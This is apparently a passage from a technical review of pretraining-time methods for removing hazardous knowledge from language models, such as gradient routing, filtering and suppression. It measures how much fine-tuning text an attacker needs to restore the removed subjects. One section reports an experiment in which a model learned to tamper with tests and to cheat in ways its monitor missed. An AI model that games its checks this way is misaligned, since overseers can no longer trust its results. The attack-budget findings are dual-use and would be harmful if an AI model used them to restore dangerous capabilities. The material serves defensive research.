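The last row teaches the model to work without the designated weights. After training, the developer sets them to zero.

Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 other units for biology, or about 2% of the layer's weights. They labeled the articles with Wikipedia's topic classifier. For comparison, they trained one model with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and another with a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

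They then fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until its loss on biology fell to that of the unfiltered baseline:

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens to parity |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Undoing masking took seven times as much text as undoing RMU, and about as much as undoing filtering. All the step counts are multiples of 25, so the difference between masking and the weak filter may be no larger than the interval between measurements.

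The comparison between methods is more useful than the absolute figure of 92 million tokens, which looks very favourable to the developer. The attacker used two-thirds as much biology text as the whole dataset contained, which was only about 137 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi's attack on a filtered model took only about 120,000. The gap is probably partly because Shilov and colleagues used 260,000 biology tokens in every step, and an attacker with little text would take smaller steps. Their attacker's text was also the same kind of Wikipedia article that the baseline had learned from, so the model couldn't catch up merely by adapting to a new style.

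The masked model was slightly worse than the filtered ones at predicting general text, which might have slowed its recovery for reasons unrelated to biology. To check, Shilov and colleagues attacked earlier versions of the filtered models, from about 80% to 90% of the way through training, when their loss on general text was close to the masked model's. The masked model took about as long to reach parity as the weakly filtered one, and it stayed ahead of the strictly filtered one for roughly the first 100 steps. General weakness therefore doesn't seem to explain its resistance. However, its loss on biology fell faster at first than the weakly filtered model's, which suggests that the deletion removed part of the knowledge only superficially.

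The advantage of masking over strict filtering was clearer in how much the model kept of related subjects. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the strictly filtered model had the same loss as an unfiltered model trained with 67% less computation. For the masked model, the figure was 38%. The masked model also predicted biology worse than either filtered model before the attack. For the weakly filtered model, though, the figure on related subjects was only 7%, and its filtering was almost as hard to undo.

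### One core and several modules

Roland and colleagues designed a version for developers who want to switch several subjects on and off independently. They call it GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. In each layer, they keep a large block of units, the core, and add one small module for each special subject. The layer adds together the outputs of whichever parts are on:

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

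Here h_in is the input to the layer, E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. To serve a model without virology, the developer sets the virology module's m to 0 in every layer.

On text about a special subject, the core and that subject's module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the text, and the core learns from it with probability p_as. The other subjects' modules stay off, so text about virology never reaches the cybersecurity module. On general text, the core always learns, and with probability p_cr, one randomly chosen module also switches on and learns.

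The value of p_as sets how much of each special subject the core learns. Roland and colleagues varied it in models trained on children's stories, where the special subjects included alien encounters. They measured the results as compute ratios, where 1 matches the baseline. When the core learned nothing from the special subjects (p_as = 0), fine-tuning brought the ratio on removed subjects back to 0.78. When the core learned from all of that text (p_as = 1), fine-tuning brought it back to 0.97, so switching off the module was almost pointless. But letting the core learn from the special subjects also made the model better. As p_as went from 0 to 1, the ratio rose from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories and from 0.88 to 1.04 on special subjects that the developer had chosen to keep.

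The purpose of p_cr is to make the core work equally well whichever modules are on. When p_cr was 0, the core's ratio on general stories was 0.98 with no module on but only 0.87 with one on. When p_cr was 1, the core came to depend on a module, and its ratio without one fell to 0.79. Middle values avoided both problems.

The main test on stories used models with 26 million parameters, with p_as at 0.3 and p_cr at 0.5. The attacker fine-tuned the models for 75 steps on 128 story excerpts from each removed topic. The comparison included DEMix, an earlier modular design with a separate module for each domain and no shared core.

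| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics, before attack | Removed topics, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Entropy maximisation | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The attack closed about 40% of the gap to the baseline for GRAM and for filtering, and about 90% of it for entropy maximisation. The difference between GRAM and filtering is too small to be meaningful with three training runs of each. The models could still write coherent stories without the removed topics. Given an opening in which a boy hears a strange whirring sound outside his home, the GRAM model continued the story with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was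 off.

DEMix has by far the lowest ratio after the attack, but only because it performs poorly on everything. Similarly, the adapters look more resistant than GRAM, but they also did worse on general stories, and this test lacks the kind of control for general weakness that Shilov and colleagues used.

Roland and colleagues then tested real subjects, training models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. The attacker used half a million tokens per subject, about 1.3% of the baseline's training data on that subject. GRAM and the adapters both roughly matched filtering on general text, on kept subjects, and on removed subjects before and after the attack. Entropy maximisation again looked effective until the attack reversed most of its effect.

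GRAM did surprisingly well here, given that p_as was 0.5 and the core therefore learned from about half of the text on each special subject. One possible reason is that the module was always on at the time and learned from all of that text, so it may have learned most of what was specific to the subject and left the core little to learn.

The adapters did as well as GRAM in this test, so gradient routing isn't the only way to get this resistance from a single network. But GRAM did better when several modules were on at once. Its performance on virology was the same with only the virology module on as with all four, even though it had never trained with all four together. When several adapters were on, they interfered with one another, and performance fell on every subject. With four modules that work in any combination, one training run can produce 16 versions of a model.

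### Text that the labels miss

So far, these results make modular models a cheaper substitute for filtered ones, with about the same resistance. The argument that they could be better concerns labeling mistakes. Suppose a training set has 10 trillion tokens, and 0.1% of it is about a hazardous subject. A filter that catches 98% of that text still leaves 200 million tokens, five times the amount of virology text that Roland and colleagues' 800-million-parameter baseline trained on. Larger models generally train on more text, so more hazardous text tends to slip through, and they also learn more from each document.

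Shilov and colleagues infer that larger models will need more accurate filters. They cite research on data poisoning, the planting of malicious documents in training data, which found that the number of documents needed to affect a model stays roughly constant as models grow. The comparison is imperfect because attackers design planted documents to have a large effect, whereas many of the documents a filter misses teach a model very little. But the risk is serious enough that a developer would want to know how quickly filtering gets worse as errors increase.

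Rathi and Radford tested this by randomly reversing some of their classifier's decisions, so that it kept some medical tokens and removed some harmless ones. They then trained models with up to 521 million parameters on the filtered data. A small increase in errors made filtering much less effective when the classifier was fairly accurate, but mattered less when it was already making many errors. Improving a good filter may therefore help more than improving a poor one.

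A developer with a poor classifier can also set it to remove anything that looks even slightly suspicious. Rathi and Radford found that this still suppressed medical knowledge well, and that with enough training the models could learn other subjects from the remaining text. But removing more text made the models somewhat worse at everything. The developer also needs a lot of useful text to spare and enough computation to make up for losing it.

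Rathi and Radford's main results are some evidence against this worry, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters. Even their best classifier labelled 11% of tokens differently from the reference labels, yet the compute slowdown on medicine kept growing with model size. If larger models had been learning medicine efficiently from the missed tokens, it should have grown more slowly or begun to fall. But the missed tokens were often isolated words in documents about something else, and models may learn less from these than from the complete papers that a document filter could miss. Rathi and Radford also labelled their data with models far more capable than the ones they were training, which frontier developers may not be able to do.

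### Absorption

Gradient routing might deal with missed text in another way. Cloud and colleagues noticed that the designated part of a network often learned more than was in the text they had routed to it, an effect they call absorption. They suggest that it happens in three stages. Labelled text first creates useful features in the designated weights, such as units that respond to virology. These features then help to predict virology documents that have no label. Because those predictions are already fairly good, training does less to develop the same features in the rest of the network.

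One of their experiments shows the effect with a single word. They trained a 303-million-parameter model and routed only the predictions of the token "California" to one position in the network's internal signal. After training, the tokens that best matched this position included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, although they had routed none of these. Their explanation of the effect holds only if the designated weights are active when the model reads unlabeled text. In DEMix, only one module per layer is active at a time, and the forest-story tests found no absorption in DEMix.

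Shilov and colleagues measured how much missed text gets through to the rest of the network. They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, designated weights for Spanish, and left some of the Spanish stories without labels. After deleting the designated weights, they compared each model's loss on Spanish with the losses of ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish. They define leakage as

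leakage = Spanish tokens that would give an ordinary model the same loss / Spanish tokens without a label

For a model with 64 million parameters and 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish, the equivalent amount was 965,000 tokens, so the leakage was about 0.007. Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by this definition, because a filtered model is an ordinary model trained on whatever the filter missed. Leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Across four model sizes, leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

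This is the most direct evidence that larger modular models could cope better with bad labels, but there are several reasons for caution:

- Leakage is a rate. At the same error rate, the largest model read about eight times as much unlabelled Spanish as the smallest, so the total amount leaked falls only if the rate falls by more than a factor of eight.
- Spanish words make it obvious which weights should handle a story. A document about vaccines gives a much less obvious signal about whether it belongs to a hazardous part of biology.
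- Deleting weights can make a model assign absurdly low probabilities to some words, which raises its loss without removing much knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other experiments, but not when they measured leakage, so some of the low leakage may be superficial.
- The measurements come from before any fine-tuning attack, so they don't show that the larger models would be harder to restore.

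Roland and colleagues tested missing labels at 400 million parameters by hiding the labels of half the training data. The filtered model and the adapters had to treat this half as general text, so they learned the special subjects from it. Their compute ratio on those subjects was 0.85. In GRAM, the core and all the modules learned from the unlabelled text together. With the modules off, GRAM's ratio was 0.60 on the special subjects and 0.96 on general text, only slightly below the filtered model's 0.99 on general text. To get this result, the researchers had to shrink the modules to about an eighth of their usual relative size and make the core slightly smaller.

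This is a harsh test of filtering, because a filter that misses half of the hazardous text would be very poor. It is an easy test in another respect. The researchers hid the labels at random, so the labelled half contained plenty of examples of every kind of document in the unlabelled half. A real classifier makes systematic mistakes, and might miss nearly everything on an unusual topic or in an unfamiliar format. Absorption would then have to carry over from the kinds of text the classifier recognises to the kinds it doesn't. The test also covers only one model size, and the ratio of 0.60 was measured before any attack.

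Ward, Hu and colleagues tested systematic mistakes in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), though on cheating rather than knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on arithmetic puzzles that it could pass by tampering with the test. Their monitor detected one kind of tampering and missed the others. When they penalised the model each time the monitor caught it, it learned to cheat in a way the monitor missed, and did so on about 26% of attempts. When they instead let the flagged attempts change only an adapter, deleting the adapter removed almost all the cheating, including the kinds the monitor couldn't detect.

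However, absorption probably wasn't the reason. The model was already earning high scores from the kind of cheating that the monitor recognised, so the other kinds never became common during training. A knowledge filter wouldn't benefit from this, because the training text is fixed in advance and contains the missed documents whatever the model does. Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on fixed examples of programming work, where this explanation doesn't apply. Routing again removed the cheating, even though they had labelled only a fifth of the examples of it. But they chose the labelled examples at random and trained each version only once, and the model could already program before the fine-tuning. The experiment therefore shows that routing can work on a large model, but leaves open whether it can keep one from learning a subject.

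There is also some doubt about the mechanism. Shilov and colleagues found that, even without masking, individual Spanish stories produced much larger gradients in the designated weights than English ones did, as expected under absorption. In the rest of the network, though, Spanish and English stories produced gradients of similar size. They think the direction of the gradients may matter more than the size. Ward and colleagues did not find a strong separation of this kind in exploratory experiments, and they call their own evidence for absorption weak.

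The most relevant result for an attacker with the weights is the Wikipedia attack at 254 million parameters. Wikipedia's labels apply to whole articles, so plenty of biology in articles on other subjects was naturally left unlabeled. Before the attack, the masked model predicted biology about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1% of the computation, compared with 4% to 5% for the filtered models. This large gap hardly affected how long recovery took. Routing had a clearer lead after fine-tuning in the forest stories experiment, but that model was much smaller and its labels were missing at random. Absorption may do more to reduce a model's ability in the removed subject on release than to slow down someone who then trains it.

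### Training costs and untested conditions

A modular model is most practical when a developer wants several versions. In Roland and colleagues' comparison at 800 million parameters, filtering took five training runs to produce five versions, while GRAM took a single run that used the same computation as training an ordinary model. Each module adds 10% to the units in the core's blocks, so storing all four takes noticeably more memory, but a user who needs one subject needs only that subject's module. GRAM can also handle more subjects. In a test on stories, its performance on removed topics stayed well below its performance on kept ones as the number of modules rose from 4 to 20, although fine-tuning recovered somewhat more of the removed topics with 20.

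A developer who wants only a version without the subject has less to gain from keeping it in deletable weights. Selective gradient masking set the model back on general knowledge by about 5% of the training computation. Filtering improved general knowledge in the same experiment, because the filtered models were trained on other text in the time saved.

It is also hard to make a model that knows the subject before deletion and not after it. Before deletion, Shilov and colleagues' model predicted biology only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 15% of the computation. Two per cent of each layer was evidently not enough to learn the subject properly without using the rest of the network. They raised the figure to 70% by designating more weights and letting biology text change some of the shared ones. But after deletion, this version predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model trained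 with 12% of the computation, compared with 1% for the stricter version and 5% for weak filtering. Roland and colleagues face the same trade-off when they choose p_as.

Small details of the training software matter too. When training large models, developers usually add up the gradients from several batches before changing any weights. If some batches are about virology and others are general text, the virology module can receive gradients not meant for it. When Roland and colleagues fixed this in a model with 200 million parameters, its compute ratio on virology with the module on rose from 0.75 to 1.11, and its ratio on removed subjects barely changed. They expect that building GRAM into a production system would take considerable work, and that some developers would prefer to avoid the complexity.

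Better routing can't fully separate subjects that depend on each other, such as ordinary biology and the biology behind weapons. Cloud and colleagues argue that routing could still be more precise than filtering, by removing a narrow ability while leaving the surrounding text available for training. Shilov and colleagues' results offer some support, since their model kept more of its knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the strictly filtered one did. But Roland and colleagues warn that if a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with useful ones, it may be impossible for any method to separate them cleanly.

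All of these pretraining experiments also stop earlier than a commercial developer would. A pretrained model is normally trained further to follow instructions, hold conversations and solve problems, and Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether this would strengthen or weaken the separation. For instance, if a developer trained the model on conversations about viruses with every module on, the core might learn what had been confined to the virology module. Ward and colleagues used routing during this later stage, but they added new adapters to an ordinary model and kept its original weights fixed, so they didn't test what happens to modules from pretraining when the core continues to learn.

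## The same small attack on models of growing size

Roland and colleagues' first comparison used only models with 800 million parameters, so it could not show whether resistance changes with size. They therefore trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and attacked each with the same amount of text. The results are the main evidence that removed capabilities become harder to restore in filtered and modular models as the models grow.

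The researchers scaled the training data compute-optimally and fixed the text on the four special subjects at 1% of the general text. At each size, they compared an unfiltered baseline with a filtered model, a GRAM model (which has a deletable module for each subject) and a filtered model with adapters. They kept virology throughout and removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. The project page by Roland and colleagues describes virology as the removed subject, but the filtered model in this comparison was trained on virology papers.

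As in the comparison at 800 million parameters, the attacker had about half a million tokens for each removed subject (512 sequences of 1,024) and made up to 200 passes over them. The text came from the same collection the baseline was trained on. The researchers kept each model's lowest loss on held-out text.

### Before and after the attack

The table gives the average compute ratio on the three removed subjects, where 1 matches the baseline:

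| Parameters | Filtering: before | after | GRAM: before | after | Adapters: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 1.09 | 0.65 | 1.02 |
| 100 million | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| 200 million | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 400 million | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
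| 2 billion | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The attack cancelled the whole effect of filtering at 50 million parameters but recovered very little at 5 billion. General weakness in the larger filtered models doesn't explain this, because the filtered models' ratio rose over the same range, from 0.93 to 0.98 on general text and from 0.90 to 1.01 on virology.

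All three methods followed the same trend. At most sizes, the removed capabilities were slightly easier to restore in GRAM models than in filtered ones, perhaps because GRAM's core learns from some of the text on the removed subjects. This difference had disappeared by 5 billion parameters. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that modular models resist fine-tuning better than filtered ones.

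The filtered model's ratio after the attack fell by 0.60 from the smallest size to the largest. About 0.25 of that drop was present before the attack, since larger models started further behind their baselines. The other 0.36 came from the attack recovering less in larger models (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding).

At 5 billion parameters, the attack changed the ratio by only 0.03. If it had as little effect on larger models, any further fall in the ratio after the attack would have to come from a fall in the ratio before it. Between 2 and 5 billion parameters, the ratio before the attack fell only from 0.427 to 0.419, so the trend may be levelling off.

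All these figures are relative to a baseline that improves with size. In their blog post, Roland and colleagues say that the bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. An attacker who wanted the most capable model would therefore still choose the largest one. After the attack, the 5-billion-parameter filtered model predicted text on those subjects about as well as its baseline had after 45% of its training. By then, that baseline had trained on over 100 million tokens about each subject, whereas the smallest baseline trained on only 2.4 million over its whole training.

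### A fixed amount of text against a growing target

Each subject made up a quarter of the special text, or 0.25% of the amount of general text. From this we can work out how the attacker's text compared with what the baseline had read on the same subject. The last column gives the share of the filtered model's gap to the baseline that the attack closed, calculated as (after − before) / (1 − before) from the unrounded ratios:

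| Parameters | Baseline's text per subject | Attack text as a share of it | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 2.4 million tokens | 22% | 115% |
| 100 million | 5.3 million | 10% | 87% |
| 200 million | 10 million | 5.2% | 54% |
| 400 million | 20 million | 2.6% | 32% |
| 800 million | 40 million | 1.3% | 17% |
| 2 billion | 101 million | 0.5% | 8% |
| 5 billion | 249 million | 0.2% | 5% |

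Roland and colleagues say it is expected that the ratio after the attack approaches the ratio before it, because the attacker's share of the text fell about a hundredfold. They add that filtering should make models hard to restore in any case. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, because it never increased the attacker's text along with the size of the model.

The share of the gap closed fell by a factor of about 22, more slowly than the share of the text. The attack's effect can also be expressed as an amount of baseline training. At 50 million parameters, the attack raised the filtered model's ratio by 0.386, and the baseline read about 0.9 million tokens on each subject in that fraction of its training. At 5 billion parameters, the ratio rose by only 0.030, but the baseline read about 7.5 million tokens on each subject in that fraction. By this measure, the same half-million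 tokens had about eight times as much effect on the larger model.

This agrees with the finding of Hernandez and colleagues that larger models get more out of a given amount of fine-tuning text. The attack may not have lowered the loss by more, though, because millions of tokens late in a long training run may improve the loss only slightly. The result also depends on the comparison. The attack was worth more training at the larger size but still fell further short, because the baseline had trained for a hundred times as long.

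The design of the attack can't explain the fall in the ratio before the attack. The budget was also large enough, at least at 800 million parameters, to restore a capability that was only hidden. In the separate comparison at that size, averaged over five choices of kept and removed subjects, the same attack raised the model treated with entropy maximisation from 0.46 to 0.91, but the filtered model only from 0.53 to 0.58.

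### When an attacker's text is really fixed

A fixed budget is realistic for models of any size if the attacker can't get more text. For example, the attacker might have only a few leaked files of a company's private code or a small set of unpublished laboratory protocols. Computation was not the main obstacle in this experiment, since by a rough estimate, 200 passes over the text for one subject would take about two hours on one high-end processor, even at 5 billion parameters.

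However, the experiment fixes the attacker's supply of text while the developer's grows. If text on a subject is scarce for everybody, a larger baseline can't train on a hundred times as much of it, and the attacker's share wouldn't fall so far. If the developer can find hundreds of millions of tokens on the public web, an attacker can probably find more than half a million. The two assumptions are most plausible together when the developer has private data, or when the attacker can't tell which of many public documents are useful.

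The second case is plausible for weapons research, if O'Brien and colleagues are right about the expertise needed to select good material. But a determined group could do that selection, and would need to do it only once. The main attack by O'Brien and colleagues used about 150 million distinct tokens, nearly 300 times the number used here.

The stand-in subjects in the scaling experiment fit the assumption poorly. The cybersecurity papers, nuclear physics papers and Lisp code all came from public collections, so a real attacker could have downloaded as much as the researchers did. To have the same 22% share at 5 billion parameters as at 50 million, the attacker would have needed about 54 million tokens per subject. Testing this would have been feasible and would have shown whether the trend holds when the attacker's text grows in proportion to the developer's.

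An attacker could also use a language model to generate text, for example by rewriting one paper as a lecture, an exam and a set of worked problems, much as O'Brien and colleagues did to train their classifier. This adds variety but few new facts. Adding new facts requires a model that already has knowledge of the subject, and someone with unrestricted access to such a model has little reason to restore a filtered one. The exception would be a closed model that answers harmless-looking questions one at a time but would refuse to help with the whole project.

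Anthropic collaborated on the research, and its summary, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, says that bypassing the protection became relatively more difficult and expensive as models grew. The experiment didn't measure how expensive a successful bypass would be. The attack reached parity on average at 50 million parameters and fell short at every larger size, so it would need more than half a million distinct tokens to reach parity on those models. The results don't show whether a model with 5 billion parameters would need more text than one with 100 million.

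Other attacks may need much less than this budget. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered 1.03-billion-parameter model matched its baseline's loss on medical papers after a fifth of it, though the baseline had learned medicine from web pages, not from such papers.

### Limits that Roland and colleagues acknowledge

They trained each model three times at the smaller sizes but only once at 2 and 5 billion parameters. This does little to weaken the evidence for the overall trend, because nearly four-fifths of the fall in the filtered model's post-attack ratio had happened by 800 million parameters. It matters more for the apparent levelling-off at the largest sizes, where a difference of 0.008 between two single runs could easily be chance.

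The training software also combined gradients from several batches differently at 5 billion parameters. At the smaller sizes, each group of batches contained only one kind of text, except when the researchers trained the baseline. At 5 billion, they mixed the kinds for every model. A conference abstract by Roland and colleagues covers sizes only up to 2 billion, so they probably added the largest models later.

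This detail can change the ratio substantially. At 200 million parameters, an ordinary model trained on all the data had a virology ratio of 0.76 under the old procedure and 1 under the new one. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's virology ratio jumped to 1.51, which Roland and colleagues call anomalous. They had trained smaller GRAM models on extra text from the special subjects to make up for the old procedure, and they didn't reduce the amount of extra text when they switched to the new one.

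The new procedure had less effect on the removed subjects, where the ratios for GRAM and the adapters barely changed in the same check. The trend is also clear from 50 million to 2 billion parameters, where the procedure was constant. However, the check did not include an attack, so the new procedure may still have affected recovery at 5 billion.

Roland and colleagues also point out that they measured only loss, which may not reflect performance on practical tasks, and that they have not tested the trend at frontier scale.

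### Other doubts about the trend

The most important remaining doubt, inferred from the experiment's setup, is that the scaling runs included no post-hoc unlearning method. The entropy maximisation result shows that the attack can distinguish a hidden capability from a missing one at 800 million parameters, but not whether it can at 5 billion. If the same half-million tokens also recovered less from larger unlearned models, part of the trend would come from the fixed budget rather than filtering. Running entropy maximisation at two or three more sizes would have tested this without new pretraining, because the baselines already existed.

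The averages also hide large differences between subjects. At 800 million parameters, GRAM's average ratio before the attack was 0.49, but the ratios were 0.76 on cybersecurity, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.07 on Lisp. Lisp has its own syntax, which a model can't easily learn from other programming languages, whereas it can pick up a lot about computing and physics from ordinary papers and web pages. Hazardous biology is probably more like cybersecurity and nuclear physics in this respect than like Lisp.

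This average could hide a substantial recovery in one subject. If an attack doubled the ratio on Lisp from 0.07 to 0.14 and left the other subjects unchanged, the average would rise by only 0.02, which is most of the rise the attack produced at 5 billion parameters. The published scaling results don't report each subject separately, so they can't show whether this happened.

They also can't show which subjects drove the trend at small sizes. At larger sizes, from 800 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's average before the attack fell by 0.074. Lisp could account for only about 0.02 of that even if its ratio fell to zero, so most of the fall must have come from cybersecurity and nuclear physics.

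After the attack, all three versions of the smallest model did better than the baseline, even though the two built on filtered data had been trained on only about a fifth as much text about each removed subject. Fine-tuning probably let the small network specialise, while the baseline had to perform well on all subjects. Fine-tuning the baseline on the same text would have shown how much of the improvement came from specialising. If small models gain more from specialising than large ones, the curve starts too high, and resistance seems to rise faster than it does.

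The attacker's learning rate is another possible cause. The researchers tied it to the pretraining rate, but they had searched for good pretraining rates only up to 400 million parameters. For the three largest models, they extrapolated from a fitted curve, and the resulting attack rates may not suit fine-tuning on a small amount of text. The way a model's weights are scaled can also affect the outcome. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* by rescaling weights in ways that left a model's answers unchanged but altered how fast it recovered.

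Finally, the compute ratio tends to fall as the baseline improves, even if the gap in loss stays the same. This effect is probably too small to explain the whole trend. It lowered the ratio by only about 0.04 in the earlier invented example without a loss floor, whereas the filtered models' ratio fell from 0.67 to 0.42 before any attack. But the real exponents could differ between subjects and model sizes, and the published curves give ratios without the underlying losses. So the direction of the trend in loss is probably right, but its size is uncertain.

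## Attacks continued until the capability returns

Roland and colleagues stopped their attack at half a million tokens, so they could not measure how much text a larger filtered model needs to match its baseline. Rathi and Radford had already run attacks that continued until the models matched, and Glarou and Jaggi later did the same. Both pairs removed medical knowledge from models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, then fine-tuned the models on medical research papers until their loss on such papers equaled the unfiltered baseline's. Glarou and Jaggi, who report how many tokens this took, found that larger models trained without medical documents were no harder to restore than smaller ones.

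### Filtering documents or single tokens

Rathi and Radford compared three filters on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Document filtering leaves out every page a classifier judges to be medical. Token masking keeps the page but doesn't train the model to predict the medical tokens, though the model can still use them as context for later words. Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

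About 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token, far too many to throw away. In the 18% of documents that the document classifier flagged, only about half of the tokens were medical. To compare token filtering with document filtering, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters on data from which they filtered between 3% and 50% of the tokens. When both methods raised the loss on medicine equally, token filtering did less damage to performance on biology.

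Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing. Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret. They used one built for Google's Gemma 2 9B and had Claude pick out about 600 medical features. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then spread the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of them. Running this on the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a classifier that needs less. It combines two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left.

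At 1.8 billion parameters, the compute slowdown on medical text was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal. A slowdown of 30 makes the document-filtered model equivalent to an unfiltered one with roughly 330 million parameters. Both slowdowns grew with model size. In models of up to 521 million parameters, masking was about ten times less effective when it began only after 40% of training.

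Some of token removal's very large lead may come from unfamiliar words rather than a deeper lack of knowledge. A model that has never read the word "catheter" has no useful internal representation of it, so it will make poor predictions in any sentence that contains it, even where the next word is easy to guess. This is an inference from how the filter works, but it is consistent with the attacks, which greatly narrowed the gap between the filters.

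### Which defence weakens fastest

When Rathi and Radford attacked the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the one treated with RMU reached parity first. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens, the masked model 3 times as many, and the model trained with token removal 13 times as many. Token removal therefore required about nine times as many tokens to undo as document filtering, although its slowdown before the attack had been more than 200 times as large. The tenfold advantage over unlearning that Rathi and Radford report in their introduction applies to token removal, not to document filtering, the simpler method that most developers would try.

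As models grew, the share of pretraining compute needed to undo each method fell fastest for RMU, so filtering's advantage over RMU widened. Filtering itself did not necessarily become harder to undo. Pretraining text grew about 30-fold across the series, so the number of tokens needed to undo filtering rose only if the share fell by less than 30-fold.

The RMU settings may have contributed to the widening. Rathi and Radford used the same learning rate, number of steps and steering strength for every model size. Glarou and Jaggi point out that the typical size of the activations varies between models, so a fixed steering strength affects each one differently. If the fixed settings suited the small models better, that would make RMU seem to weaken with model size.

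### Suppressing the subject during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi asked whether a developer could do more with the removed documents than leave them out. Their document filter was already strict. It removed the most medical fifth of the training text, including 99% of the medical documents, but more than half of the documents it removed were harmless and non-medical.

The DETER method adds suppression to this filter. Every 50 steps of pretraining, it takes one step of gradient ascent on documents from the most medical 5% of the original text, normally at five times the current learning rate. The ordinary steps in between repair most of the damage to other subjects. DETER adds about 2% to pretraining compute.

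The timing of suppression matters. Glarou and Jaggi also applied gradient ascent to the same documents after pretraining, in a model with 521 million parameters. Undoing this took only 6% more text than undoing filtering alone, whereas undoing suppression during pretraining took 13.5 times as much.

An optimiser keeps running averages of past gradients, and DETER keeps one set for ordinary training and another for suppression. When Glarou and Jaggi let the two share a set at 113 million parameters, the model's loss on medical papers before the attack was 10.99 above the baseline's, against 0.47 with separate sets. But almost all of the extra loss vanished in the first few steps of the attack, and the attacker needed about the same amount of text in both cases (1.62 and 1.66 times as much as for filtering alone). Sharing also badly damaged the model's performance on biology, a neighbouring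 subject, where it raised the loss by 25.6.

The main results are the numbers of tokens the attacker needed to reach parity, in millions:

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

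For document filtering, the count fell by 0.03 million tokens from the smallest model to the largest. This is less than the 0.04 million used in one step of the attack, so it is safest to call the count flat. The fall may be real, though, since the count also fell between two models pretrained with AdamW instead of Muon, from 0.27 million tokens at 113 million parameters to 0.19 million at 224 million, a difference of about two steps. The fall under AdamW also means that Muon is probably not the cause. Rathi and Radford had stopped using Muon because it left their larger models undertrained, which could have lowered the count because an undertrained baseline is easier to match. Neither set of models shows any sign of a rise.

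Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to models that had never been taught medicine, so the RMU column shows only what RMU adds to filtering. Adding RMU increased the text needed to recover the capability by 34% to 47%, with no clear trend. These results can't confirm or refute Rathi and Radford's finding that RMU weakens faster than filtering.

Suppression is the only method whose count rises steeply, from three times filtering's count to 20 times. General ability drops only slightly, with loss on ordinary text at most 0.04 above the baseline's. Performance on biology drops more. At 521 million parameters, loss on correct answers to biology questions was 0.70 above the baseline's with suppression, compared with 0.40 with filtering alone.

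These budgets are all small in absolute terms, as Glarou and Jaggi note. At a rough 7,000 tokens per paper, the attacker needs about 15 papers to match the baseline's loss for the largest model after filtering, and about 300 after suppression. By a similarly rough estimate, training on 300 papers would take about a minute on one high-end processor.

### Changed settings and single runs

For the models with 1.03 billion parameters, Glarou and Jaggi changed two settings to keep general performance comparable with that of the smaller models. They lowered the suppression learning rate from five times the ordinary rate to three times, and raised the share of tokens the token filter removes from 15% to 20%.

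With token removal, the attacker needed the same number of tokens at 224 and 521 million parameters. The number rose only when the filter also became stricter, so part of the rise probably comes from the stricter filter. The change to the suppression setting probably made the trend for suppression look weaker. In tests on smaller models, stronger suppression increased the number of tokens the attacker needed until that number levelled off, so the attacker might have needed more than 2.09 million tokens under the original setting.

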